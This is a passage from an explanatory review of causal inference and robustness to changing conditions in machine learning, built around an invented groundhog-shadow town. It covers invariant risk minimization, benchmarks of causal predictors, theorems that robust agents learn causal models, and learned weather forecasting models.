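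*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 194 public models that match images with descriptions. It tested them, without further training, on general image recognition, on hair colour with gender as a misleading cue, and on whether a car was a city or a country type. In the car pictures, both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could be misleading. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a larger model or dataset always went with a better score and 0 would mean no such tendency.

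| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| General recognition, average accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Car type, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. Moving to a larger model raised general accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy on the cars by 4.2 points. But the worst-group results were very uneven, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one series, accuracy fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that size doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

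The contents of the training data seem to matter as well as the amount. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 79% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the averages come from different types of model, and models trained on another filtered dataset of similar size averaged only 50%. Their largest model had 3.6 billion adjustable numbers, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems.

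*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested whether superficial properties of retrieved documents, such as their format, affect models that use those documents to answer questions. In one family of models, robustness to five types of such features mostly improved with size, but for three of them it dropped significantly between the 32-billion-parameter model and the largest, which had 72 billion. DeepSeek-R1, which was built from DeepSeek-V3 and trained to reason at length, was less robust than DeepSeek-V3.

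The table below compares the effects of more data and longer training. Here, a proxy is stable if its links to the outcome stay the same.

| Kind of increase | Effect on chance correlations | Effect on stable proxies | Effect on causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases of the same kind | Fewer look convincing, if the number of candidates stays the same | Better estimates, with accuracy levelling off at the strength of the association | More exact frequencies, but no explanation of them |
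| More variables | More coincidences for a search to find | A better signal can make a weak proxy redundant | The data may include a cause without anything to identify it as one |
| More varied conditions | Coincidences from one place tend to fail in another, but mixing places can create new correlations | Failures elsewhere show how far the proxy can be trusted | Can rule out some explanations, especially if someone set a variable from outside |
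| Longer training | More opportunity to memorise accidents of the training data | Easy proxies come first and often remain after the network learns a better rule | None by itself |
| Larger model | More capacity to memorise them | Can use more complicated proxies, with mixed effects on reliance on misleading ones | No guaranteed gain |

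## What can a causal model answer that an accurate predictor cannot?

Suppose a ski club in the invented town wants long winters and offers to buy a floodlight so that the groundhog will have a shadow every 2 February. The town's record accurately shows that a long winter follows 62% of mornings with a shadow and 38% of mornings without one. But the club can't use the record to decide whether to buy the floodlight, because the weather determined whether there was a shadow in the recorded years, and the floodlight would change that.

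Switching on the light would be an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. To work out what an intervention would do, the club needs a causal model, a description of which variables influence which.

### Seeing a shadow and making one

In the town's causal model, one arrow runs from the weather pattern to the shadow and another from the pattern to the winter. No arrow connects the shadow and the winter. The probability of any combination of the three is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

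P(pattern) × P(shadow | pattern) × P(winter | pattern).

For someone who sees a natural shadow, the probability of a cold pattern rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so P(long winter | shadow) is 0.62.

The floodlight makes a shadow in any weather. The pattern no longer influences the shadow, so the club has to cut the arrow between them and delete the factor P(shadow | pattern). The other two factors stay as they were. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the general rule: delete the factor for every variable that somebody has set, and keep the rest. A shadow made by a lamp is no evidence about the pattern, which is still cold with probability 0.5. In Judea Pearl's notation, which marks an intervention with "do",

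P(long winter | do(shadow)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The club would be wasting its money, and the town would lose a useful signal as well.

Pearl (2018) gives a commercial example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. A shop can't tell from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the new price. A predictor trained on the same data might forecast next week's sales very well, as long as the shop kept setting prices as usual.

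According to *Causal programming* (2018), one can calculate the effect of an intervention without running an experiment, using ordinary records and a causal graph that leaves out no common cause. The floodlight calculation used only frequencies that an observer of all three variables could have recorded. The only other information it needed was which arrows to remove to represent the intervention, and the graph supplied that.

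### What would have happened otherwise

Pearl ranks questions in three levels. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates them with medical examples: what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. The last question is counterfactual because it concerns how a past event would have gone under different conditions.

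Suppose last year had a shadow and a long winter, and a resident says that a tarpaulin over the burrow would have prevented the long winter. In the town's model, the winter would have been just as long with probability 1, because the resident already knows how it turned out and the tarpaulin would have changed only the shadow. The probability of a long winter is therefore 0.62 when someone sees a shadow, 0.5 when someone makes one, and 1 when last year's shadow is hypothetically removed.

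That answer required only knowing that the shadow has no effect on the winter, but most counterfactual questions require more. Suppose last year had a mild pattern and a short winter. Would a cold pattern have made the winter long? A long winter follows 80% of cold patterns, but that rate may not apply to last year, because its short winter could be evidence about its other conditions. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) sets out Pearl's three-step procedure for such questions. The first step uses what happened to update beliefs about the background conditions, the second sets the pattern to cold in the model, and the third calculates the outcome under those same background conditions.

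The town's figures don't include the background conditions, and different assumptions about them lead to different answers. Perhaps in 60% of years the winter would be long under a cold pattern and short under a mild one, in 20% it would be long under either, and in 20% it would be short under either. Or perhaps the winter follows the pattern in 80% of years and does the opposite in the other 20%. Both assumptions give a long winter 80% of the time after a cold pattern and 20% after a mild one. But the probability that a cold pattern would have made last year's winter long is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% under the first assumption and 100% under the second.

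Even a machine that could set the weather pattern wouldn't settle the question, because nobody can run the same year twice. *Causal programming* makes this point about randomised trials, since a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. In general, answering such questions requires knowing the exact function that connects causes to effects and the distribution of the background conditions, but here the experimental frequencies narrow the answer to between 75% and 100%.

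### Three explanations of one record

The townspeople have never seen the weather pattern. In their records, a shadow and a long winter occurred together in 31% of years, neither occurred in 31%, only a shadow in 19%, and only a long winter in 19%. A common cause such as the weather pattern would produce these figures, but so would a shadow that makes long winters more likely, or a long winter that somehow makes an earlier shadow more likely. The table compares these three explanations.

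| What causes what | P(long winter given shadow) | P(long winter given do(shadow)) | P(shadow given do(long winter)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern causes both | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The shadow affects the winter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| The winter affects the shadow | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

We can confirm only the first column of numbers from the record. A million more years of data would make those numbers more precise but would not favour any of the three explanations.

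Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If some situations never arise in the data but would arise under an intervention, models that fit the data perfectly can give different predictions for those situations, and any learner risks at least a certain amount of error, however much data it has. They also trained image networks on 60,000 examples, each showing three handwritten digits whose ink colour correlated with the size of the number. The networks made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. When the researchers changed a single digit so that colour and shape no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, as often as a rule based on colour alone would.

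### What could decide between them

An experiment would be the most direct way to find out whether shadows affect winters, which the forecasts alone can't show. Each February the town could toss a coin to decide whether to floodlight the burrow or cover it. If shadows affect winters, the shadow should still match the winter in 62% of years. Otherwise the rate should fall to 50%. Telling these rates apart would take about 134 years, as it did with the ordinary record.

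An experimenter with many candidate models should choose interventions on which they disagree. In a procedure by Khanzadeh and colleagues, the experimenter makes such an intervention, discards the models that predicted the wrong result, and repeats until no intervention within the budget separates the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, the remaining models must all agree with it about every intervention within the budget. Khanzadeh and colleagues used this procedure to find out whether networks were responding to the shape or the colour of a digit, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

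Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, describe someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crow and would discover the mistake by moving somewhere without roosters. Finding a situation that exposes such a mistake can be very slow if the experiments are random. In one of their examples, a program must make a long series of correct moves to reach that situation, and random moves produce a correct series of 20 about once in a million attempts. They therefore rewarded a program for actions that tested its current causal graph. In a small simulated world, that program arrived at better graphs than programs that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward.

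The order of events alone can rule out some explanations. The shadow appears on 2 February and the late cold comes afterwards, so the cold can't affect the shadow. This eliminates the third row of the table, but not the first or second.

Existing records from other places can serve as experiments. In one town, television lights give the groundhog a shadow every year, yet only half the winters are long. If shadows affected winters, 62% of them should be long. The comparison works only if the towns are otherwise alike, since a warmer town could have fewer long winters even if shadows did lengthen them.

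Finally, assumptions about the form of a relationship can reveal its direction. Suppose a cause is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and its effect equals the cause plus a random error between −1 and 1. For any value of the cause, the effect varies over a range of 2. But the range of possible causes depends on the effect. An effect of 5 could have come from any cause between 4 and 6, while an effect of 10.9 must have come from a cause between 9.9 and 10. If an analyst can assume that the error is unrelated to the cause, only one direction fits the data. This method doesn't work when the cause and the error both follow a bell curve, because both directions then fit equally well. It also doesn't work for the yes-or-no entries in the town's record.

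### When the link reverses

Suppose the climate changes so that cold patterns now usually bring cloud on 2 February and mild patterns usually bring clear skies. A shadow appears in 30% of cold years and 70% of mild ones, the reverse of before, but each pattern still affects the winter in the same way. The town's learned rule, which forecasts a long winter after a shadow, is now right only 38% of the time.

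*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* calls the floodlight a perfect intervention, because it disconnects the shadow from its cause. The change in climate is an imperfect one: the pattern still influences the shadow, but in a new way. In the causal model, only P(shadow | pattern) is out of date. After a shadow, the probability of a cold pattern is now 0.3, so

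P(long winter | shadow) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38,

and the town should forecast an early spring. Reversing the rule makes it right 62% of the time again.

A town without a causal model could also discover this by recording new shadows and winters, but it would need about 134 years to be confident that a shadow now meant a long winter was less likely. If meteorologists could identify each year's pattern in hindsight, a town with the causal model could detect the reversal in about 47 years by the same test, because the pattern is more strongly linked to the shadow than the shadow is to the winter. If a meteorologist told the town with the causal model that cold patterns now brought cloud, it could correct its forecasts the same day, whereas a town that only knew how often long winters follow shadows wouldn't know how to use this information.

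A causal model's advantage in adapting to a change depends on what has changed. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models of a cause and its effect, and found that the model with the correct causal direction adapted much faster when the change was to the cause. Similarly, if cold patterns became rarer in the town, a single number in the causal model would change, while a table of forecasts would need two new entries, one for years with a shadow and one for years without. But the reversed link changes how an effect responds to its cause, so the paper's result on speed doesn't cover it.

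### Must an agent that adapts know the causes?

A causal model is enough to adapt to a known change. Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, a system also needs a causal model to cope with many different changes.

An agent observes some features, makes one decision, such as a forecast of the winter, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible. Before it decides, someone tells it what has changed in the environment. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting or flipping its value, and choosing between such changes at random. They can affect any variable in the environment, including ones the agent never observes.

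If the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of everything that influences its score, along with all the probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error in the probabilities that grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

The theorem assumes that the variables include every common cause, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its score. It also assumes that no single decision is best under all conditions, since an agent that could always make the same decision would have nothing to learn. The theorem can fail in a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average.

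The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a forecaster must decide without looking at the burrow, and gets two points for correctly forecasting a long winter and one for correctly forecasting an early spring. Forecasting a long winter is then the better choice whenever its probability is above one third. We tell the forecaster that, with probability q, someone will floodlight the burrow, and that otherwise some higher power will force an early spring. The probability of a long winter is q × P(long winter | do(shadow)), so a perfect forecaster switches from one forecast to the other at

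q = 1 / (3 × P(long winter | do(shadow))).

The switch comes at q = 0.67 if shadows have no effect, and at 0.54 if they affect winters as in the table's second row. An observer can find the switch by trying different values of q and watching the forecasts, then calculate the effect of the floodlight from it. Covering the burrow instead would put the switch at 0.67 if shadows have no effect and at 0.88 if they do. The full proof repeats this for every variable, holding all the others fixed, to recover the whole graph.

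The town's ordinary record fits both of these switching points, so a forecaster who has seen only that record can't know which is right. Doing well in all the tests therefore requires causal knowledge. But under ordinary conditions, the best forecast after a shadow is a long winter whichever explanation in the table is true. A forecaster who gives it has no regret, and an observer can learn nothing about causes from it. So the theorem doesn't apply to someone who predicts well in a world that stays the same. It also doesn't guarantee that training in many environments will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data can't identify the model, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt.

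### Objections and extensions

*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a blog post that explains the proof, objects that real agents have to notice changes through their senses, while the agent in the proof is given a description of each change. One of the paper's authors replied in a comment that adapting without being told is harder, so the conclusion also holds for any agent that can do it. The reply is correct, but it requires the premise to assume an even more capable agent.

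The post also argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the proof recovers. An analyst chooses a list of variables and works out a causal graph from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't show that the agent contains or uses such a graph. With a different list, the analyst would get a different graph from the same agent. Richens and Everitt formally claim only that the agent's decisions are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it limits what we can infer from it about how an agent works.

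Later papers relaxed several assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), works through small examples, but it assumes the agent always makes the best decision and the analyst already knows which variables are directly connected to that decision.

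Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal of up to n successive steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

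When an outcome has an even chance of occurring and goals take 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. But an agent that cares only about the next step can act perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. Pursuing new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If one variable affects another within a single step, the agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is the cause.

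*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this work to agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random, or see only part of their environment. Nayebi also proves that even an agent that knows the exact probability of each result of each action may be unable to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened had it acted differently, just as the two descriptions of the town's winters gave different answers about last year.

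### The price of a causal model

Leaving an arrow out of a graph is an assumption, and it may not be testable from the data. Suppose the town adopts a model in which shadows affect winters. The model fits the record perfectly and makes the right forecasts, but it wrongly implies that covering the burrow with a tarpaulin would reduce the share of long winters from 50% to 38%. A town that used the shadow only for forecasting would have made the same forecasts without paying for a tarpaulin.

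Adjusting for a badly measured common cause is not much better than leaving it out, as the example of ice cream sales and drownings showed. A shadow has no effect on the length of winter, but if an analyst compares only years with the same reading on the town's flawed instrument, it still seems to raise the chance of a long winter by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 before the adjustment.

Hidden variables also cause trouble for learners that experiment. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which two states look the same to a program but lead to different outcomes. The program's earlier actions determine how often it reaches each state, so the causal graph that fits best depends on how the program acted while collecting the data.

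Richens and colleagues list other obstacles to learning an accurate model of the real world, including its complexity and the limited supply of data. Learning such a model may also not be worth the effort. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that a causal model is useful to an agent only to the extent that it leads to useful actions, and that many organisms thrive with little ability to form one. An approximate model is still worth having for people, who have to solve many kinds of problems.

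Checking a model by experiment has limits. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a feasible intervention could separate two models can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many variables. Their guarantee also holds only if the true model is among the candidates. In some of their tests, every candidate relied on a part of the network that the network itself bypassed, and the procedure could still finish normally and issue a false guarantee. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

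## Do predictors built on causes hold up better when conditions change?

When the link between the weather pattern and the shadow reversed in the invented town, the shadow rule began to fail, but a forecaster who could see the weather pattern would still have been right 80% of the time. Many researchers expect predictors built on causes to be more reliable in general when conditions change. If an outcome keeps responding to its direct causes in the same way while other things change, a predictor that uses only those causes should also work in new places.

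Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out a mathematical version of this idea before testing it. They assume that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and that new conditions can change any feature by any amount but can't change how the outcome depends on its causes. Under these assumptions, the rule that follows the true causal relationship has the smallest worst-case error, meaning the error under whichever conditions are worst for a given rule. This guarantee doesn't cover milder changes, under which another rule may do much better.

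### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A program had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers deliberately recorded the wrong answer for a quarter of the pictures, so a program that identified every digit correctly would match the recorded answer only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, with one colour standing for low and the other for high. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reused the design, the colour matched the recorded answer in 80% of pictures in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

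Across the two training sets, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. When they disagree, colour is right more often, so a program that maximises its training accuracy will follow colour and be right 10% of the time in the test.

But comparing the training sets gives a clue, because the colour's link to the answer differs between them while the shape's link stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues call each set an environment. Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for a summary of the pictures for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A summary based on shape meets this condition, unlike one based on colour.

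In practice, the program minimises the sum over all environments of

error + λ × slope²,

where the slope is how fast the error in that environment would change if someone scaled all the forecasts up slightly, and λ is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose colours, shapes and answers are all written as +1 or −1, and the program uses squared error. The best weight for colour is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. A single colour rule has to compromise at 0.7, which is too confident for one environment and too cautious for the other, so its slopes are 0.14 and −0.14. The best weight for shape is 0.5 in both, so its slopes are zero. But the colour rule has the lower total error, 1.02 compared with 1.50, so the shape rule wins only if λ is above about 12. A developer who chose λ by checking accuracy on more pictures from the training environments would pick a smaller value and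 end up with the colour rule.

The method can fail in other ways too. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested it on variations of the coloured digits. The practical version failed most visibly in those where colour had the stable link and shape didn't.

A feature can have a stable link to an outcome without causing it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two groups of patients with different skin tones. One symptom's link to the disease changes with skin tone, but another's may not. If the second symptom's link stays the same, a predictor that uses that symptom along with the causes is as stable as one that uses only the causes, and it may be more accurate.

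### A simulated reversal

Fokoué (2026) ran a simpler simulation of the same kind in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. The colour matched the answer with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, a predictor trained in the ordinary way reached about 99% accuracy on the training data but only 14% in the test. A predictor that used only the shape stayed near 85% on both.

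Fokoué built the reversal into the test, so the simulation shows how much a reversed link can hurt predictions but not how often links reverse. If the colour had kept its meaning, ordinary training would have beaten the shape-only predictor by about 14 points. If the link either holds or reverses in each new place, these figures imply that the shape-only predictor is better on average only when the link reverses in more than about one place in six.

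In another of his simulations, reversing a link made the error of an ordinarily trained predictor 18 times as large, while the error of a causally adjusted predictor rose by only 6%. But only the adjusted predictor had data on the common cause behind the unstable feature, so some of its advantage may have come from that extra information.

Fokoué also offers a proof that a predictor can't do well in every environment if it uses features that aren't causes. Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, it concerns systems that must cope with a wide range of changes. The proof assumes that any feature whose link to the outcome never changes is a cause, which the skin cancer example contradicts.

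### Sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors on changes that nobody had designed to make them fail. They collected 16 tables of data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and split each along a natural division. For example, models that predicted income were tested on New England after being trained on the rest of the United States, and models that predicted who had voted were tested on the South.

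Nastl and Hardt consulted published studies to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome could hardly affect it. Of the 23 features for predicting income, only age, sex, race and place of birth qualified. A larger group of 15 "arguably causal" features included those four plus others such as education and occupation. They put education in this group because it leads to better-paid work, but income can also affect education, since people need money to pay for college. They classed some features, such as being on Medicaid, as effects of the outcome, because Medicaid is a public health insurance programme that requires a low income.

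In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were at least as accurate as models that used either selection of causal features, within the margin of error. This was true both in the places where the models had trained and in the new places. In seven tasks, models that used only the clearly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome every time.

In seven tasks, models using all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new place than the causal models did. Models using the strict causal selection lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they simply predicted the more common outcome.

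Five tasks had features that were effects of the outcome. Models using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the places where they were trained, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new places. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new places in all five tasks.

Invariant risk minimization and other methods based on causal ideas could be tested on the eight tasks that had enough environments, and none improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Programs that try to discover causes from data usually found none. One program listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, although the influence more plausibly runs the other way. Another, run on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

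Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features in each of 14 tasks. Only a few significantly outperformed the full set, all in a task about predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Each of those selections left out the skill that the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the data. The mix of skills differed considerably between schools, but the researchers couldn't fully explain why dropping this feature helped.

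### Why did more features help?

Part of the answer is that the strict selection left out many real causes. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) used the same groups of features on eight of the tables. With XGBoost, a standard method, average accuracy in new places was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from adding features that may well be causes. With three of the four other methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so the small differences mean little. But the averages suggest the main mistake was using only the causes that researchers were sure of.

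Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both what households earn and whether they receive food stamps. If nobody records the policies, the link between income and food stamps can differ from state to state, even though income is a real cause of eligibility. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to all the environments together sloped downwards. Forecasts in new environments improved when the model also used a second feature, which the hidden cause influenced but which had no effect on the outcome. As a proxy for the hidden cause, this feature helped the model use the real cause correctly.

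Their evidence that this happens in the real tables is weaker. They found that the features, the outcomes and the links between them all differed across environments. A hidden common cause would produce such differences, but several unrelated changes could too. Also, their measure of how much the outcome's dependence on the features changes is about 2 in seven of the eight tables. These estimates can't be right as they stand, because the measure can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome.

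Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation. If a new place has the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best rule from the old place should still be the best, and standard methods often come close to finding it. This holds if cases with the same features have the same outcomes about as often in both places, but it can fail otherwise. In the invented town, making cold patterns rarer changed only the proportions of the four combinations of shadow and winter, and that was enough to change the best forecast after a shadow.

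Causal relationships can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A predictor that used class size in both states could make large errors even though class size is a real cause.

### What the benchmarks test

Tests on image recognition gave a similar result. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimization, compared it and other specialised methods with ordinary training on several sets of images. No specialised method consistently did better, according to Nastl and Hardt. They also report that a 2023 comparison using data in tables found much the same.

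Kostin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that ordinary training is still frequently better on realistic benchmarks, for two reasons. The training environments usually don't show which features have stable links to the outcome, and even when they do, those features may predict it poorly in the new environment.

However, the results depend on the benchmark. Ignoring an unstable feature can improve accuracy only if the feature is misleading in the test, and an average over many test environments can hide the few where it is. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) presents a method that tries to separate causes of the outcome from its effects. On real data, the method had about the same average accuracy as others, but the highest accuracy when methods were compared on each one's worst environment. The paper calls for more real datasets that include such difficult environments.

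Nastl and Hardt agree that showing the value of causal methods will probably require different datasets, and say that proponents of these methods should supply them. However, a dataset chosen because an unstable link reverses would have the same limitation as Fokoué's simulation. It could show which method handles a reversal best, but datasets collected for other reasons are better evidence of how often a developer will face one.

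### Relearning the unstable features

Discarding an unstable feature wastes any information it still carries. In the coloured-digits test, colour predicts the wrong answer 90% of the time, so a program that reversed this prediction would be right 90% of the time. In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed a method that can discover such a reversal without correct answers from the new environment.

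The program first learns to predict from the stable features alone. In the new environment, it uses those predictions as provisional labels, and then learns how the unstable features relate to them. Finally, it combines both kinds of feature. With the coloured digits, the provisional labels come from the shape and are right 75% of the time. If the colour matches the true answer with probability c, it matches the provisional label with probability

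0.75 × c + 0.25 × (1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5 × c.

In the test pictures this is 30%, and solving for c gives 10%. The program can detect that the colour has reversed even though a quarter of its provisional labels are wrong.

Reddy and colleagues point out that the calculation in Eastwood's method requires the colour to be unrelated to the shape among pictures with the same answer. This condition holds for the coloured digits but not for the invented town. Suppose the town treats its flawed instrument, which predicts the winter correctly 68% of the time, as the stable feature, and tries to relearn the reversed shadow. The shadow matches the instrument's forecast in 38% of years. From this, the calculation gives 17% as the share of years in which the shadow matches the winter, but the true figure is 38%. The estimate is wrong because the instrument and the shadow both depend on the weather pattern,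 so they remain related among years with the same kind of winter. The town would trust the reversed shadow more than the instrument, and its accuracy would fall from 68% to 62%.

Reddy and colleagues report that ordinary training was competitive with the method on a medical dataset not built for this purpose. The gains in cases like the coloured digits are therefore far from certain to carry over to real data.

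A forecaster who can obtain some correct answers from the new environment doesn't need provisional labels. Kostin and colleagues studied this situation for rules that add up weighted features. The forecaster has several candidate sets of features, trains a rule on each with plenty of old data, and uses the new cases to choose between them. If there are M candidates and the best one's error is lower than the others' by at least Δ, the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to

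ln M / Δ.

Choosing the rule with the lowest error on the new cases may instead require a number of them proportional to 1/Δ². With a Δ of 0.01, that means tens of thousands of cases rather than hundreds, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably find the better rule with far fewer new cases, even with unlimited old data. The candidates tend to differ more when conditions have changed a lot, so that is when knowing which features might be stable helps most.

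### Which changes favour which predictor?

In the coloured-digits example, whether a predictor built on causes holds up better depends on what changes. The table gives the accuracy of three predictors in a new environment: one that uses only shape, one that uses colour as it did in training, and one that relearns the colour from provisional labels. The comparison assumes plenty of new, unlabelled pictures.

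| What changes | Shape only | Colour as learned | Colour relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| The colour becomes random | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| The colour is right only 10% of the time | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| The shape is right only 55% of the time | 55% | 85% | 55% |

In the last row, the link between the cause and the outcome changes, and the causal predictor becomes less accurate. Relearning doesn't help, because the program still treats its provisional labels as right 75% of the time. It therefore estimates that the colour is right only 57% of the time and goes back to using the shape.

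When a predictor is trained in one ordinary place and used in another, such as a different group of states, the evidence favours using all the features rather than only the causal ones. In simulations where Nastl and Hardt controlled what changed, using all the features also predicted best, except when a large change was limited to effects of the outcome. In that case, causal features predicted best.

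Features that depend on how people record or respond to things are more likely to change abruptly. Nastl and Hardt describe models trained on records from 2001 and 2002 to predict hospital deaths. When the hospital replaced its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the entries by the bodily quantity they measured. This supports choosing features by what they mean, although the groups may not correspond to causes of death.

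Knowing the causes matters most when people will act on a forecast in a way that changes the correlation it relies on. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model treated them as low-risk, so a doctor who followed it would have sent them home without that care.

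## What do AI systems trained only to predict learn about the world?

The people in the invented town had only the groundhog's shadow to predict from, while an AI weather model starts from the state of the whole atmosphere, including the pressure patterns the townspeople never saw. Its developers still train it only to predict what comes next, without telling it what causes what. It could learn something like the physics of the atmosphere, or a huge number of rules like "shadow, then long winter". Either would give accurate forecasts in ordinary conditions, so researchers have looked for conditions in which the forecasts would differ.

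### Forecasting from past weather

A conventional weather model solves physical equations. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each one, and calculates how they will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until it has a forecast for next week. The equations can't represent anything smaller than a box, so programmers add approximate formulas for smaller things, such as a single cloud.

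A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the usual method as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, NN is the network, and Δt is often 6 to 24 hours. The training data cover about 40 years. The network receives one state, forecasts the next, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error, much as the town's small network did. For longer forecasts, each output becomes the next input.

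*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that represents each state of the weather with about 87 million numbers: 84 variables on a grid with points about 28 km apart. Nobody programs into the network the rule that differences in pressure drive the wind.

Physics still influences learned weather models through their training data. No one has 40 years of measurements covering the whole atmosphere, so most developers train on ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with the output of a physics-based model. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most learned models depend on physics-based systems for both their training data and the starting state of each forecast.

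Because squared error favours the average outcome, training on it causes a problem when the weather could go either way. If a storm is equally likely to turn east or west, the average path runs between the two, where the storm won't go. Newer models therefore produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts. Alet and colleagues train theirs with a score called CRPS, which gives an ensemble the penalty

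average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|,

where x and x′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble and y is the outcome. Suppose the outcome will be 0 or 10 with equal probability. If every forecast is 5, the penalty is 5. If half of a large ensemble says 0 and half says 10, the penalty is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The score rewards the ensemble for showing both possibilities.

### How accurate are they?

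The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based model that researchers most often use for comparison. In February 2025 it also began issuing forecasts from a learned model, AIFS. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS is better for most variables, with errors 5–15% lower in the medium range (a few days to two weeks ahead). In tests of the ensemble version, ECMWF found improvements of up to 25%, but worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. ECMWF upgraded both the learned and the physics-based systems on 12 May 2026, so these margins may have changed.

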